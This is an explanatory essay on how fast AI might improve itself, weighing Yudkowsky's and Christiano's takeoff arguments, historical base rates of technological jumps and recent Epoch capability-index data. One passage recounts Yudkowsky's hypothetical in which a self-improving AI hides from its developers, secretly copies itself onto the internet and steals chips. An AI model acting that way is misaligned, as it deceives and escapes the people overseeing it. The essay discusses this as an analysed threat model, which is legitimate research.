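Martin's AI needs nothing except intelligence to improve itself. Real AI research also requires computers to train models and run experiments. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* treats intelligence and computing power as separate inputs. As the AI improves, it does more of the thinking, but the computing power for experiments stays fixed. If experiments are the bottleneck, much smarter AI researchers may not work much faster.

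More detailed models also need more guesses. Martin's equation has five numbers to fill in, including the starting level and the threshold. METR (2026), an organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, published a deliberately simplified model with eight such numbers, based on another group's model with 33. In most of the simplified model's simulations, AI becomes between a thousand and ten million times more efficient by 2035, a range wide enough to be consistent with both sides of the argument.

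Ord points out that equations like Martin's also leave out the time each round of improvement takes. Somebody has to design the next system, train it and put it to work before it can help with the one after. If each round takes at least a minimum time, only a limited number of rounds fit into any finite period, so intelligence can't become infinite within that period, however much each round adds. Ord expects progress to speed up until the rounds can't get any shorter. It might then continue at a very fast but steady exponential rate before levelling off.

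This matters a great deal for the fast cases above, where the climb from the threshold to infinity takes 34 days. Suppose each round takes a month and the AI's gains only count when the round is over. Starting from 3, the leader in the sudden and fast takeoff is at 5.8 after one month, 15.7 after two and 88 after three. It never reaches infinity, which makes the mathematics more sensible, but the gap doesn't close. The rival, seven and a half weeks behind, is only at 5.8 when the leader is at 88. Ord warns that self-improvement would widen the distance between a leading AI and one a few months behind, and make it more likely that the winner takes everything.

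### Several projects and one number

The leader and the rival in these examples do not interact. Neither hires the other's staff, copies its methods or buys its products, and the leader does nothing to hold the rival back. Some of these interactions would narrow the gap and others would widen it.

Grace compared a project that makes all its own improvements with one that gets most of its help from outside. Both start at a tenth the size of the rest of the world and grow at the same pace. The independent project takes off much sooner and more abruptly. The other reaches crossover only when it is as large as the rest of the world, because until then the world contributes more to the project's progress than the project itself does. Martin's equation treats all outside help as a constant, so it can't show whether a project would become independent.

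It also measures intelligence with a single number, and nobody knows what the number means. Ord gives the example of computer chess, where ratings have risen at a roughly steady rate. A rating is a logarithm of the odds of beating a particular opponent, so the same progress is exponential when measured by those odds.

The gap between the two projects also depends on the scale. In the sudden and fast takeoff, the leader is at 30 and the rival at 2.9, which sounds overwhelming, but on a logarithmic scale they are at 3.4 and 1.1. You can't tell from either pair of numbers whether the leader's AI could break into the rival's computers or overpower an army.

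## Arguments that AI will cross a threshold, and the objections since 2008

Martin's growth model produces a jump only if the user sets d high. The equation doesn't show that d is high, so people who expect a jump need a reason from outside the model. Since 2008 they have offered four reasons. Self-improvement might work like a nuclear chain reaction, which either dies out or runs away. AI might lack some component that would make all the others useful. Human evolution seems to contain a jump of this kind. A new AI might be able to use a large stock of idle hardware or written knowledge all at once.

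Some of these arguments support a jump in what AI can do (a jump in level), and others support a jump in how quickly it improves (a jump in rate). An argument that seems to support a jump may show only that progress will be fast.

### Self-improvement as a chain reaction

When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, each of which may split another atom. Some neutrons escape or hit something that absorbs them. The multiplication factor, k, is the average number of further splits that each split causes.

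Two piles of uranium might look identical even though only one can keep a reaction going. Suppose 1,000 atoms split at the start in each pile. If k is 0.999, they cause 999 splits, which cause 998, and after 10,000 rounds the reaction has stopped. If k is 1.001, there are about 22 million splits in the ten-thousandth round.

Yudkowsky applies this to AI. When an AI improves itself, the improvement may help it find others. Below some level of ability, each improvement leads on average to less than one more, and the improvements eventually stop. Above that level, each leads to more than one, and the AI keeps improving. AI is getting better, so at some point it will cross that level, and its growth will change abruptly. In a 2008 post on recursive self-improvement, a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, he argued that a loop like this should either peter out or explode. Steady growth would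 require a very particular pattern of diminishing returns, which he saw no reason to expect.

Hanson agreed that sets of tools sometimes improve one another very quickly. But he thought these bursts usually run out, and that no more than three in human history had been big and lasting enough to change how fast the world economy grows. AI Impacts similarly objects that positive feedback loops are common but very few become fast and strong enough to dominate everything else, so the existence of a loop is weak evidence of an explosion. A commenter on Overcoming Bias told Yudkowsky that the loop was ancient, since brains have always shaped the next generation of brains through people's choice of mates. The commenter still expected a dramatic change once humans drop out of the loop and it can run at full speed.

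In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) replied that the change will come in stages, starting with AI that speeds up research a little. Each new system would then be one more step in an acceleration already under way.

The mathematics of chain reactions gives him some support, because a reaction with k below 1 still does something. If people make one improvement to AI, it leads to k more, those lead to k² more, and so on, which adds up to

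1 / (1 − k)

The total is 2 if k is 0.5, 10 if k is 0.9, and 100 if k is 0.99. So if k rises gradually, people will see their own research count double, then tenfold, then a hundredfold before AI can continue the research without them. The threshold arrives without warning only if k jumps from near zero to above 1.

Like Martin's equation, the factor leaves out how long each round takes. With k at 1.001, the reaction needs 693 rounds to double. That takes less than a second if each round lasts a thousandth of a second, but 58 years if each round is a month of AI research. An AI that crosses the threshold can improve without help, but it may do so very slowly.

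Yudkowsky and Christiano resumed the dispute in *Comments on "Takeoff Speeds"* (2021), where Yudkowsky expected weak self-improvers to come only shortly before strong ones. Humans took about 10,000 years to go from being mediocre at improving their own thinking to being barely able to build AI, a very short time by evolutionary standards. He guessed that the matching period for AI might be a month, or even an hour. He also thought that AI, unlike humans, can read its own source code and test changes on copies of itself.

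Yudkowsky gave an example of how this might happen. A laboratory uses an AI on a dozen internal projects, where it helps a little with building smaller AIs. The laboratory then sets the next version to work on itself. The results are exciting, so the staff give it ten times as much computing power, and it builds an AI with much more general abilities. This new AI works out that there are humans it should hide from, and secretly builds another version of itself elsewhere on the internet. That version steals more chips and becomes superintelligent. Yudkowsky stressed that this was only one possibility. He wanted to show that a dangerous AI could share 95 percent of its code with a predecessor that had far less than 95 percent of its effect.

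Christiano didn't see why AIs that improved themselves more slowly would have so little effect. If human researchers take a year to double AI's abilities, AI should overtake them once it can also do this in about a year. Yudkowsky seemed to think AI would take over the research only when it could double its abilities in ten seconds. And if one AI could take off in a day, an AI that could take off in a month should have existed years earlier and taken off first.

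Yudkowsky asked exactly when in prehistory human intelligence was as fast as evolution. The question is fair, but Christiano's argument doesn't need an exact date. It requires that a slow self-improver can be built and that somebody builds one. Yudkowsky's own scenario includes a slow self-improver, and depends on the laboratory moving past that system before anyone has done much with it.

Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* calls the comparison with neutrons confusing, because AI has no obvious equivalent of lost neutrons. It gives the example of an immortal man who can edit his own brain and needs a year to find a change that raises his IQ by one point. He would probably become superintelligent eventually, so in a sense he is already past the threshold. But how long this takes depends on whether the second point needs more than a year, because he has used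 up the easiest idea, or less, because he is now slightly smarter.

The same essay questions whether an AI must be able to do all of AI research before it can do most of it. In some laboratories, interns do much of the work and need a brilliant professor only for the hardest problems. Technologik's *Musings on Recursive Self-Improvement* predicts a period in which researchers and increasingly capable AI agents solve problems that neither could solve alone. Both points make it more likely that k would rise gradually.

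Martin's objection applies even if Yudkowsky is right about how the process ends. We know roughly how fast AI improves now, and an AI that beats people at everything relevant to AI research would probably improve itself much faster, but we can't infer from this whether the change in between is sharp or gradual. Bostrom's graph of takeoff has two sharp bends, one when AI reaches human level and another when it starts doing most of the work of improving itself. Martin drew a smooth curve over it that ends up just as steep. To argue for a jump, you also have to show that AI just above some level can improve itself in a way that AI just below it can't.

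If somebody could show this, the chain-reaction argument would support a jump in rate. Otherwise it supports only fast progress, and only while there are improvements left to find. *Why AI may not foom* gives the example of a program that is 25 percent efficient, whose efficiency can double only twice before it reaches 100 percent.

### A missing component

General intelligence might depend on several abilities that are nearly useless until somebody combines them, just as four digits of a five-digit code won't open a safe. If AI already has most of these abilities, it would become very capable as soon as someone supplied the last one. In another version of the argument, a single insight provides most of the gain by itself.

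Yudkowsky's example was the human mind. Chimpanzees already have perception, concepts, and memory for events and skills. He suggested that adding some ability to reflect on their own thinking would produce something like a human.

Martin compared three technologies to see when progress jumps. Guns improved continuously. Early guns were worse than crossbows, and the arquebus, which existed by the fifteenth century, was easier to use and did more damage but fired more slowly and much less accurately. Muskets and rifles came later. Each of these guns depended on inventions that either worked or didn't, but there were so many inventions that overall progress looked smooth. Progress became much faster during the industrial revolution, but it still didn't jump.

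Powered flight arrived suddenly. The Wright brothers learned from earlier pioneers such as Otto Lilienthal, who built gliders, but they made several breakthroughs of their own within a few years. They tested wing shapes in a wind tunnel, built a light enough engine and worked out how to steer. There aren't many useful stages between a machine that can't fly and one that can. But Martin thought the jump happened mainly because hardly anyone was working on the problem, which let one small team make several advances in a row.

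Nuclear weapons are his example of a jump that more effort would not have prevented. A chain reaction doesn't happen until everything it needs is in place, so even a huge research programme gets no small explosions along the way. (His illustration is muddled. He describes a project with enriched uranium but no way to simulate an implosion, whereas the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima didn't use implosion. The general point survives.)

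Martin thought AI was unlikely to resemble aircraft, because human-level AI would be so valuable that many people would be trying to build it. If so, the case for a jump depends on AI resembling nuclear weapons.

Hanson's main objection in 2008 was that useful tools depend on many small ideas. His example was Douglas Engelbart, an engineer who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart gathered a skilled team, and in 1968 he showed a thousand computer professionals the mouse, email, video conferencing and hypertext. Despite this strong start, the team never became radically productive, even at improving its own tools. It lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that the outcome would have changed much if Engelbart had been able to see modern software, because making such tools work takes thousands of small insights from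 a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky answered that Engelbart's team lacked a strong enough feedback loop. He focused on how quickly a project's output becomes an input to its next round of work, and how much each success helps with the next. He thought this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart didn't. Hanson wasn't sure he understood the argument, and couldn't see why AIs would build on their successes any more than human teams do.

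Hanson had listed "lumpy design", where quality depends on a few crucial choices instead of many small ones, among the conditions that let one competitor leave the others far behind. Yudkowsky accepted the whole list, but they disagreed over whether AI is lumpy. One case, Engelbart's failed team from the 1960s, can't settle that, but it does show that having the key insights early, along with tools that help build tools, isn't enough to get far ahead.

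Christiano's more general objection is that whatever someone builds, someone could usually have built a slightly worse version slightly earlier. A slightly worse AGI would still be enormously valuable, so somebody would build it and put it to work. If it is worth raising money to train an AI that could take over the world, it was almost certainly worth raising half as much six months earlier to train a weaker one that could still transform the world.

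Yudkowsky thinks this confuses how much of a design exists with how much it can do. Nobody launched a currency with 95 percent of Bitcoin's ideas a year before Bitcoin and got a tenth of the transactions. He also pointed out that an AI system may fail completely until its developers learn about batch normalization, a technique that makes neural networks easier to train. Christiano agreed that this will happen all the time to individual projects, but he didn't expect it to happen to the best ones, because they have already made the easy improvements. This is a good answer for tricks that other people already know about, but not for one that nobody has found.

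For that reason, much of the argument in 2021 was about where the money goes. Yudkowsky imagined a world that spends a trillion dollars on AI, nearly all of it on approaches slightly different from the one that leads to AGI. One company could then spend a billion dollars on the right approach before anyone else had spent a hundred million on it. The Wright brothers' work was a tiny part of the world's spending on transport, and other people's investment in trains made little difference to them. On this view, AI could still develop as aircraft did even if the whole field is very well funded.

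Christiano replied that the work isn't so easy to separate. He said the methods that help with general problem-solving are mostly the same ones that companies use for everything else, so any improvement would already be worth a lot to them. But he thought jumps were more likely where people had invested little, or where investment suddenly rose. He said his view would become more like Yudkowsky's if the world went from having spent $100 billion on AI research in its history to spending $1 trillion in one year.

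Another version of the missing component is universality, Christiano's term for an AI's ability to keep learning on its own until it can do almost anything, given enough time. If becoming universal brought a huge gain, that would be a natural place for a jump. Christiano answered that developers will want universality as early as they can get it, and will accept a slower or more expensive AI in exchange. The first universal AIs should therefore be weak in other ways.

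Yudkowsky found this very plausible but didn't think it led to a slow takeoff. He argued that a weak universal AI may become powerful when its owners give it a hundred times as much computing power. It may also start with skills that humans lacked when they first began to think deeply. Software could already write computer code, do precise arithmetic instantly and, unlike any human, become superhuman at the board game Go after a day of playing against itself. The reply weakens Christiano's case, because an AI can be worse than a human in some ways without being worse overall.

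A jump in technical performance also needn't be a jump in value for money. AI Impacts imagines that guns are a hundred times more useful if their bullets travel just over 500 metres per second. Manufacturers would foresee this and be willing to spend almost a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed might then leap, but so would the price, and buyers would get only slightly better value than before. AI Impacts thinks nuclear weapons may have followed this pattern, since explosive power per kilogram jumped while explosive power per dollar may not have. But if AI suddenly gained a dangerous ability, a high development cost would not make it less dangerous.

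Martin tried to find the exact point of disagreement using a list of abilities that the computer scientist Stuart Russell thought AI still needed. He imagined an AI that recognises objects, understands language, builds on what it has learned and discovers new kinds of action, but is bad at managing its own thinking. He expected Christiano to say that this AI would be reasonably useful compared with one that had all the abilities, and Yudkowsky's colleagues to say that it would be much less useful. His own intuition was closer to Christiano's, though he didn't know how far to trust it.

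If the last component makes AI directly useful, the level of AI's abilities jumps when it is added. If the component instead allows AI to keep improving itself, the rate of improvement jumps, and AI's abilities may look ordinary for a while afterwards. Intelligence having many parts doesn't imply either jump, as the example of guns shows. Proponents would have to show that the parts are of little use separately, and there is no agreed way to find this out before building them.

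### The evolution of humans

Evolution has already produced general intelligence once, and the last stage seems to have been sudden. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only a few million years ago. Human brains are about three times as big as chimpanzee brains but work in much the same way. Yet humans have built cities and spacecraft, while chimpanzees depend on humans not to destroy their forests. So a small change to a mind can make it much more powerful, and a small change to an AI might do the same.

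An Astral Codex Ten essay points out that the number of neurons roughly quadrupled between rhesus monkeys and chimpanzees, and again between chimpanzees and humans, but only the second increase led to anything spectacular. The essay also scales the last 500 million years of evolution to the period of AI research since 1955. On that scale, the seven million years between our ape-like ancestors and us correspond to about one year of AI research. The essay admits that there is no good reason to think AI will keep to evolution's timetable.

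Christiano replied that evolution wasn't selecting for the ability to invent things or pass on knowledge. Chimpanzees that were slightly better at either would have had few extra offspring, so evolution left simple improvements unmade for a long time. Once those improvements began to increase reproductive success, they came quickly. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make AI useful. If a simple change would make their product ten times better, they will make it as soon as they can, so usefulness should rise smoothly.

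Astral Codex Ten compares this to a company that spends years designing brilliant products but forgets to set up a sales department. When it finally does, its sales go from nothing to millions overnight. The jump happens only because the company had ignored sales, and one that cared about profit from the start would have grown more steadily.

AI Impacts agrees, and doubts that the gain came from individual intelligence at all. Humans may be powerful mainly because language lets large groups of them learn from one another's discoveries. The timing fits this, since people with brains like ours lived as foragers for most of their history, and no change in the brain explains why some of them later built nuclear reactors. The change from ape-like ancestors to humans therefore looks more like a jump in the rate of progress than in the level of ability.

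A reader of Christiano's essay raised the harder case of the mathematician John von Neumann. Von Neumann was far better at science and technology than an average person, despite having a brain of roughly normal size and no great evolutionary difference between them. Christiano thought his answer still applied, because evolution wasn't selecting strongly for scientific talent among humans either. He accepted that the answer was weaker here, since humans come closer to being selected for such talent than chimpanzees do.

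Yudkowsky objects that Christiano has found a difference between evolution and AI research but hasn't shown that it matters. Evolution produced humans by adding a fairly small number of genes to an ape. Those genes spread because they helped with things like making hand axes and outwitting rivals, yet the resulting brain could also learn chemistry and metallurgy. So some small changes to a mind improve performance in a huge range of subjects at once, and they exist whether or not anyone is looking for them. Developers who look for them might find them sooner, but wouldn't necessarily find a series of half-useful versions first.

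In *New report*, which announced his *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky suggested that bigger brains must have brought increasing benefits as human ancestors evolved, presumably because the wiring had improved. Otherwise there would be no reason for brains to keep growing, given how much energy they use. He warned against treating the figures as a direct measure of how much intelligence a brain of a given size produces.

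In a 2020 response to Christiano, the AI researcher Richard Ngo split Christiano's argument into two claims. The first is that human progress would have been much less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture, the ability to learn from others and build on what they know. The second is that people, unlike evolution, will keep finding and making the simple changes that would greatly improve their AIs. Ngo gave the first claim a 50 percent chance and the second 30 percent, and said both figures were rough.

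On the first claim, Ngo considered three reasons why chimpanzees have so little culture:

- **It may not be much use to them.** Culture might pay off only once an animal has other skills, such as a good memory. Ngo put 40 percent on this being the main reason.
- **Evolution may have missed it.** Language needs both a speaker and a listener, so one animal with a slight talent for it gains little. This fits Christiano's view best, and Ngo gave it 45 percent.
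- **It may be too hard.** Culture might need many complicated changes to the brain. Ngo gave this 15 percent.

The first reason rests on a simple calculation. Suppose each animal that learns a skill has a 90 percent chance of passing it on correctly. The skill then survives for an average of ten generations. At 95 percent it survives for twenty, and at 99 percent for a hundred, so small improvements in copying give others much longer to build on the skill. Usefulness could therefore rise sharply even if selection for culture had been strong and constant all along.

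Ngo doubted the second claim more. Researchers have overlooked simple ideas for long periods. After Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert published *Perceptrons*, a book critical of early neural networks, much of the field dismissed an approach that turned out to be extremely powerful. Developers may also be unable to select for what they want. They train a neural network on tasks they can measure and hope it learns something more general, but they don't understand most of what happens inside it. General intelligence could then be a side effect of training, much as it was of evolution.

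A critic answered that Ngo treated evolution as selecting for intelligence inefficiently, when it wasn't selecting for intelligence at all. A physics student who has ignored abstract algebra might learn it in weeks once her research requires it, because she already knows so much related mathematics. Her knowledge of algebra jumps only because she hadn't been studying it. The critic thought that developers plainly are selecting for intelligence, so their progress should look more like her gradual progress in physics.

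Ngo's reply still has some force, because people can want something without being able to train for it. But he moved only slightly towards expecting a very fast takeoff, partly because he wasn't confident these were the right questions to ask. Scott Alexander of Astral Codex Ten, who is sympathetic to Yudkowsky, also thought nobody should rely much on the comparison with chimpanzees.

The human case shows that a large gain in power can follow a small change in design. This supports the possibility of a jump, most naturally a jump in the rate of progress, since people took so long to use what their brains made possible. But it is only one example, and evolution was selecting for something other than that power.

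### Idle hardware and unread books

The last argument starts from an overhang, a stock of resources that existing AI can't use well. Suppose the world has far more computing power than the first human-level AI needs. The AI's developers could run thousands of copies, or build a much larger version, without waiting for new chips. *Superintelligence 6* notes that a project might grow by several orders of magnitude just by buying more hardware. In 2021 Yudkowsky described an AI with a brain a hundred times as big as the first working version's and some thoughts ten thousand times as fast.

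Written knowledge might be an overhang too. Martin gives the example of an AI that suddenly reaches human-like understanding of language. It could then read every existing book in parallel, while a person needs a lifetime to read a few thousand.

There is reason to expect that whoever first builds AGI will have spare hardware. AI Impacts describes three uses of computing power in building AGI: searching for a design that works, training a system based on it, and running the system. People tend to think that the search takes the most computing power and running the system the least. If so, anyone who has enough hardware for the search should be able to run a great many copies of whatever they find.

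AI Impacts replies that a slightly better AI would take over hardware that slightly worse AIs were already using. Similarly, when a company releases a better audio player, millions of people can install it at once, but the quality of audio players doesn't jump, because those people already had slightly worse ones. The number of copies would leap only if the new AI were much better than everything before it, and in that case the jump in quality would have happened before the copying.

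The same reasoning applies to making one AI bigger. If adding hardware brings unusually large gains for its cost, developers will have noticed and bought a lot of it well before their AI gets near human level.

AI now seems less likely to gain the knowledge in books all at once than it did in 2008. GPT-3 learned from a huge quantity of text while it was still, in Yudkowsky's opinion, neither as smart nor as deeply general as a chimpanzee. Language models have therefore been using up this overhang of knowledge gradually, as Christiano's argument would predict. But Yudkowsky thinks they learn mostly shallow patterns. If he is right, an AI that understood more deeply could learn much more from the same books.

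Ngo gave a reason why weaker systems might also fail to use up spare hardware. If ideas and computing power can substitute for each other, steady growth in computing power will smooth over the gaps between ideas. But some ideas make better use of whatever hardware is available. The longer people take to find one of these, the more hardware it will have available, and the bigger the jump when they find it. Ngo was very uncertain, but he thought AI research might be moving toward such ideas, as researchers rely less on building human knowledge into their programs and more on general methods that improve with scale.

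An overhang therefore makes a jump in level bigger, but something else has to start the jump. The trigger might be the addition of a missing component, or a decision by people, as in Christiano's exception, where people refuse to use AI for research and later decide to use it.

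## How often technologies jump, and what AI progress has looked like

None of the arguments for a threshold shows that AI will jump. How seriously to take them depends partly on how often technologies jump and whether AI has already done so.

### The search for past jumps

AI Impacts began collecting cases of abrupt progress in 2015 and had examined 38 trends by 2020. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) describes the method. The researchers listed inventions that might have caused a jump, using their own knowledge, online searches and suggestions from the public. For each invention, they chose a measure, such as the weight of cotton one person could clean in a day, and gathered historical figures. They then judged whether the earlier trend was linear or exponential and calculated how many years ahead of it each new record was.

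The researchers found 88 discontinuities equal to more than ten years of progress at the earlier rate, including 39 equal to more than 100 years. Many of these came from data too patchy to establish the earlier trend with confidence. Only ten events caused a jump of more than 100 years that was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
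|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
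| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| First nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power for a given weight | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A new ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Warmest temperature at which a material superconducts | 140 |

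Some of these jumps happened because someone wanted something that hardly anyone had wanted before. The Paris Gun fired shells 25 miles into the air, when the previous known record was about one mile. It was inaccurate and its shells carried little explosive, but Germany wanted to frighten the people of Paris. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time without being worth building. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its engineer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought a ship that size was a good idea, and it lost money for years. These are poor precedents for AI because many people are already trying to improve it.

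Nuclear weapons are a better precedent, because they used a source of energy that no earlier explosive had used. Grace (2015) found that the power of a given weight of explosive had doubled less than twice in 1,100 years, then doubled more than eleven times at once. The superconductor also came from a surprise in basic science. Physicists had thought their theory ruled out superconduction above about 30 kelvin, but the new material superconducted at over 90.

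Transatlantic flight shows how smooth trends can produce a jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 could fly at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners of 1909. If it had been able to cross the Atlantic, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend. But it couldn't fly nearly far enough, so it had no effect on the record for the fastest crossing. Planes' speed and range kept growing. By the time a plane could cross nonstop, a distance of about 1,600 miles, it was about four times as fast as a liner.

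Missiles followed the same pattern, and Grace thinks someone could have predicted their jump. An unpowered projectile has to travel extremely fast to cross an ocean. Anyone who noticed that rockets were improving faster than planes could have worked out that the record for crossing the Atlantic would jump as soon as a rocket had the range, though the jump surprised people who were watching the record itself.

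Whether a technology jumped also depends on what you measure and what earlier trend you assume. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was still quicker for any message of more than about 1,400 words. The *Great Eastern*'s 400-year jump shrinks to between 11 and 13 years if you assume ship sizes were following a hyperbolic curve, which fits the warships of the time better.

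Jumps were much more common in product features, such as the size of a ship, than in other measures, with 4.6 per trend compared with 0.7. This gives some support to Christiano's view that progress is smoother where people are trying hard to improve the thing being measured, though Grace listed that as a question for future research. She also noticed that the rate of progress changed sharply in 15 of the 38 trends, and that in 14 of those 15 at least one of these changes coincided with a jump. For example, the record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a jump and by 5.7 degrees a year after it. Grace called this a quick observation that somebody should check, but if the pattern is real, a jump in AI's abilities would be a reason to expect faster progress afterwards.

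### From a list of jumps to a base rate

AI Impacts found at least one large, clear jump in 12 of its 38 trends, or 32 percent. But its researchers were looking for trends that might contain jumps, and AI Impacts (2019) warns that its cases are probably heavily skewed towards large ones. So 32 percent is at best a loose upper limit on the share of all technology trends that contain such a jump.

Even in these trends, large and clear jumps averaged only about one per thousand years, though they accounted for about 14 percent of all progress. In 2018, AI Impacts had verified about five jumps of more than ten years and called the base rate extremely low. By 2020, Grace thought jumps were more common than she had believed, partly because the team kept finding them where it hadn't expected any, but she still thought they were not very common.

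In *A prior for technological discontinuities*, the forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid the selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably weren't thinking about jumps. He read about each one and judged that 19 had jumped, 13 might have and 18 probably hadn't. He called 12 of the jumps big, which is 24 percent of the list. He then assumed that a third of those 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves four technologies, or 8 percent of the list.

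An AI Impacts researcher checked this against the technologies that both AI Impacts and Sempere had studied. AI Impacts had found large, clear jumps in three of the seven that Sempere had called big jumps, so his guess of a third was reasonable. The researcher added that some entries on the list, such as robotics, cover many separate technologies. A field that broad could easily contain a jump somewhere even if jumps are very rare, and the jump might not matter. For example, a sudden improvement in predicting geopolitics might make people worry about a takeover, but one in diagnosing cancer wouldn't.

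As a rough base rate, therefore, a technology has a one in ten chance of a large jump at some point in its history, and about a one in a thousand chance in any given year. For AI, Sempere raised the first figure to 30 percent, and guessed that the chance per year is 2 percent if AI is the kind of technology that jumps. He admitted he had no principled way of choosing these numbers.

A commenter on Sempere's essay thought the exercise missed the point, because almost anything looks continuous with enough hindsight and data. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous from the Aztecs' point of view. Sempere replied that he hadn't been explaining jumps away, and that if he had, his 24 percent would be too low. But the question about the Aztecs is a good one, because the gap between their ships and Spain's was what endangered them. European shipbuilding didn't have to jump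 for that gap to be enormous, just as a smooth takeoff could still produce what Martin calls a practical discontinuity.

### Whether AI is an exception

Two of AI Impacts' trends were about AI, and neither contained a jump of more than ten years. One was the ratings of the best chess programs, which rose so steadily between 1984 and 2018 that a four-year lead over the trend in 2008 stands out. The other was image recognition, where the neural network AlexNet won a 2012 contest by a wide margin, and its win led much of the field to take up neural networks. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of the trend, but that trend covered only two years, so it is weak evidence either way.

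A jump could also come from a sudden increase in spending. In the comments on Sempere's essay, a reader imagined that the United States had secretly been running an AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project for five years. It would have cost about a trillion dollars, ten thousand times as much as the largest AI projects of the time. But the computing power used in AI was growing so quickly that even that increase would have put the secret project slightly less than four years ahead.

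Hanson proposed a more direct test of whether AI research is unusually lumpy, meaning that more of its progress comes from a few big advances. He was responding to AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, without using human knowledge of the game, and beat earlier Go programs. Yudkowsky considered this strong evidence for his side. Hanson answered that one big earthquake shouldn't change your estimate of how often big earthquakes happen, although two in a row might.

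His test uses citations, which count how often later papers refer to an earlier one. Research published in *Science* had found that when citations are measured relative to a field's average, their spread is nearly the same in most fields. For example, a paper with 100 citations in a field that averages 10 and a paper with 500 in a field that averages 50 both have ten times the average, and roughly the same share of papers reach that level in each field. Hanson reasoned that in a lumpier field, a few papers would have a much larger share of the citations. He saw no sign that fields differ in this way, and expected recent machine learning to look like the rest.

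But he didn't analyse machine learning separately. He offered the test as something that could change his mind, and invited others to look for unusual lumpiness in the data. He also noticed a possible flaw in the test. Researchers might heavily cite the best paper in their field just because it is the best, even if it is only slightly better than the second-best. Citations would then have the same spread in every field, even if some fields were much lumpier than others. Hanson thought this unlikely, and suggested that the value of patents might be a better measure.

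A reader raised a more serious problem. The many small improvements behind the first nuclear bomb might have been cited about equally, but the explosive yield still went from nothing to about 22 kilotons once the last of them was in place. So Hanson's test helps us judge whether one brilliant idea will put a team far ahead, but it gives little evidence about whether AI will become much more powerful when someone adds the last missing component.

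### One number for AI progress

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI development, combines the results of many tests into a single score called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scale is arbitrary, and Epoch fixes it by giving 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from June 2024, and 150 to OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025.

In Epoch's table from early September 2026, GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, has a score of 126.2. Over the fifteen months between its release and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, the best score rose by about 3 points a year. Twelve weeks after Claude 3.5 Sonnet, OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It scored 135.8, which was 5.8 points higher than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. At the earlier rate, that gain would have taken 1.9 years. Subtracting the twelve weeks it actually took leaves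 a discontinuity of about 1.7 years.

How many years of progress the gain represents depends on the earlier rate. Epoch's estimate for models without this kind of reasoning is 6 points a year, partly because it includes some models released after o1-preview. At that rate, the gain equals only about one year of progress. o1-preview's score is also uncertain, with a range of 132 to 139. Neither the choice of rate nor the uncertainty in the score brings the jump close to ten years. For a ten-year jump, o1-preview would have needed about 161 points, and the first model in the table to score that high is GPT-5.5 Pro, in April 2026.

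AI therefore made ten years of progress, at the old rate, in the 22 months after Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two biggest steps came from the first reasoning models. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 6.6 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet and slightly above o1-preview, which was released the same day. The full version of o1 added another 6 points three months later. Each step equaled about two years of progress at the old rate. Since then, no new record has beaten the last by more than 3.2 points. So progress can be very fast by earlier standards without any one system jumping far ahead of the one before it.

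The rate of progress did change. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* puts it at about 8 points a year before April 2024 and 15 afterwards, using data back to 2021, although the scores from before 2023 are very uncertain. Growth in METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete sped up by 40 percent in October 2024. In Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, progress sped up on three of four measures, and two separate straight lines fitted those three better than the other curves Epoch tried. The likely reason is the arrival of reasoning models.

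Under Martin's definition, a sudden switch to faster growth is a discontinuity even if the level of ability barely changes. The 2024 change might qualify as a small one. It roughly doubled the rate, whereas the jump in the sudden and fast example calculated from Martin's equation multiplied it by 16. The change may also have been less sudden than it looks. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* acknowledges that real accelerations might be more continuous than its detection method assumes. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in roughly a straight line, by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a new method for calculating the index, introduced in November 2026, so later scores may not be comparable with these.

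### Why test scores leap

Progress on individual tests often looks much more dramatic. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, all of which people can solve. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best AI model scored 0.50 percent when it came out in March 2026. In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on the foundation's Standard harness, the software it uses to test every company's models in the same way.

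A score like this can't go below 0 or above 100, so it moves slowly near either end and quickly in the middle. Suppose a model starts at 0.5 percent and its odds of solving a puzzle triple every month. Its score rises to 1.5 percent after one month, then to 4, 12, 29 and 55 percent over the next four months. It gains one point in the first month and 26 in the fifth, although the odds grow at the same rate throughout.

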